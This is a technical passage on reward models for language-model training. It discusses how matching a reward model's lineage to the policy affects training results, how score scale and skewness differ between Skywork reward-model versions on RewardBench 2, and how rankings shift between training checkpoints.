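In the first row, a gap of almost 19 benchmark points made practically no difference to the policy. The three reward models based on Llama Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were best at selecting responses, but training the policy with them improved it by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage is meant narrowly here, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training.

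The cause is unclear, but it may be partly a preference for familiar text. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked that model's responses, or those of close relatives, slightly higher than the other reward models did, whichever preference data they had learned from. *One Bias After Another* suggests that such sensitivity to style could explain part of the lineage effect. It measured the correlation between a response's score and how typical the response was of a particular language model. In absolute value, these correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

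A difference in score scale could also explain the gap. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs that had gone badly, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325, and still found the gap. This changes the pressure by a factor of only about 1.5, so it rules out only a modest mismatch in scale. All three Llama-based models also start from the same checkpoint, so the experiment tests only one change of lineage.

Still, the result suggests that moving a reward model to a new base model without changing the policy's base model is risky. The new version could look better on a benchmark and in best-of-n selection but produce a worse policy.

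### Successive versions of one model

Most of these studies compare models from different developers or models trained for an experiment. Published comparisons of successive versions of the same reward model are scarce. Some of the best available evidence comes from Skywork's models, which happen to appear in studies with other aims. Malik and colleagues report these scores on RewardBench 2:

| Version | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
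|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, v0.1 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

The change from v0.1 to V2 of the Llama model is large enough to prove that the two versions disagree substantially. On at least 23.8% of the prompts with precise instructions, such as a ban on certain letters, one version must pick the correct response while the other does not.

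The change from v0.1 to v0.2 of the Gemma model is harder to interpret. The averages are almost equal, but individual domains move by up to 3.3 points in either direction. The gain in factuality is about 14 of 475 prompts. Whether that is more than chance depends on d, the number of prompts that only one of the two versions gets right, which the published accuracies don't show. If the versions are really equally accurate, the difference in their number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about √d. If d were 14, with all 14 prompts in favour of v0.2, the gain would be nearly four standard deviations. If d were 100, split 57 to 43 in favour of v0.2, the gain would be 1.4 standard deviations and could easily be luck.

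The same two Gemma versions look far less alike in the one-token experiment. On the "greatest thing" prompt, v0.1 has a mean score of −30.4 and a variance of 12.0, while v0.2 has a mean of −9.3 and a variance of 1.0. The difference in means is only an offset, but v0.1's scores are also 3.4 times as widely spread. If full responses show the same ratio, a developer who switched from v0.1 to v0.2 without lowering β would cut the reward's pressure on the policy by more than two thirds.

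The two versions differ in more than their units. The distribution of scores has a skewness of 0.88 in v0.1, with a long tail of high-scoring tokens, but only 0.07 in v0.2. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the skewness, so the two versions can't be rescaled copies of each other. The difference may lie mostly in tokens that no policy would write. The study's scores are public, so a developer could check this by repeating the comparison on plausible answers only.

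Christian and colleagues also compared checkpoints from the same training run. They ranked the whole vocabulary with the reward model after 4,000 steps and again after the final step, 9,578. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was about 0.75 for the Llama model and 0.85 for the Gemma and Qwen models. Training between the two checkpoints therefore reordered about 12% of token pairs for Llama and 7 or 8% for the others, even though the recipe had not changed. These figures again describe mostly implausible answers to one prompt.

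None of this measures how well two successive versions agree on full responses from a policy. The Skywork models are openly available, so anyone could measure that agreement with a few hundred prompts. The retraining baseline would still be missing, because it requires rerunning the developer's recipe with a new seed.
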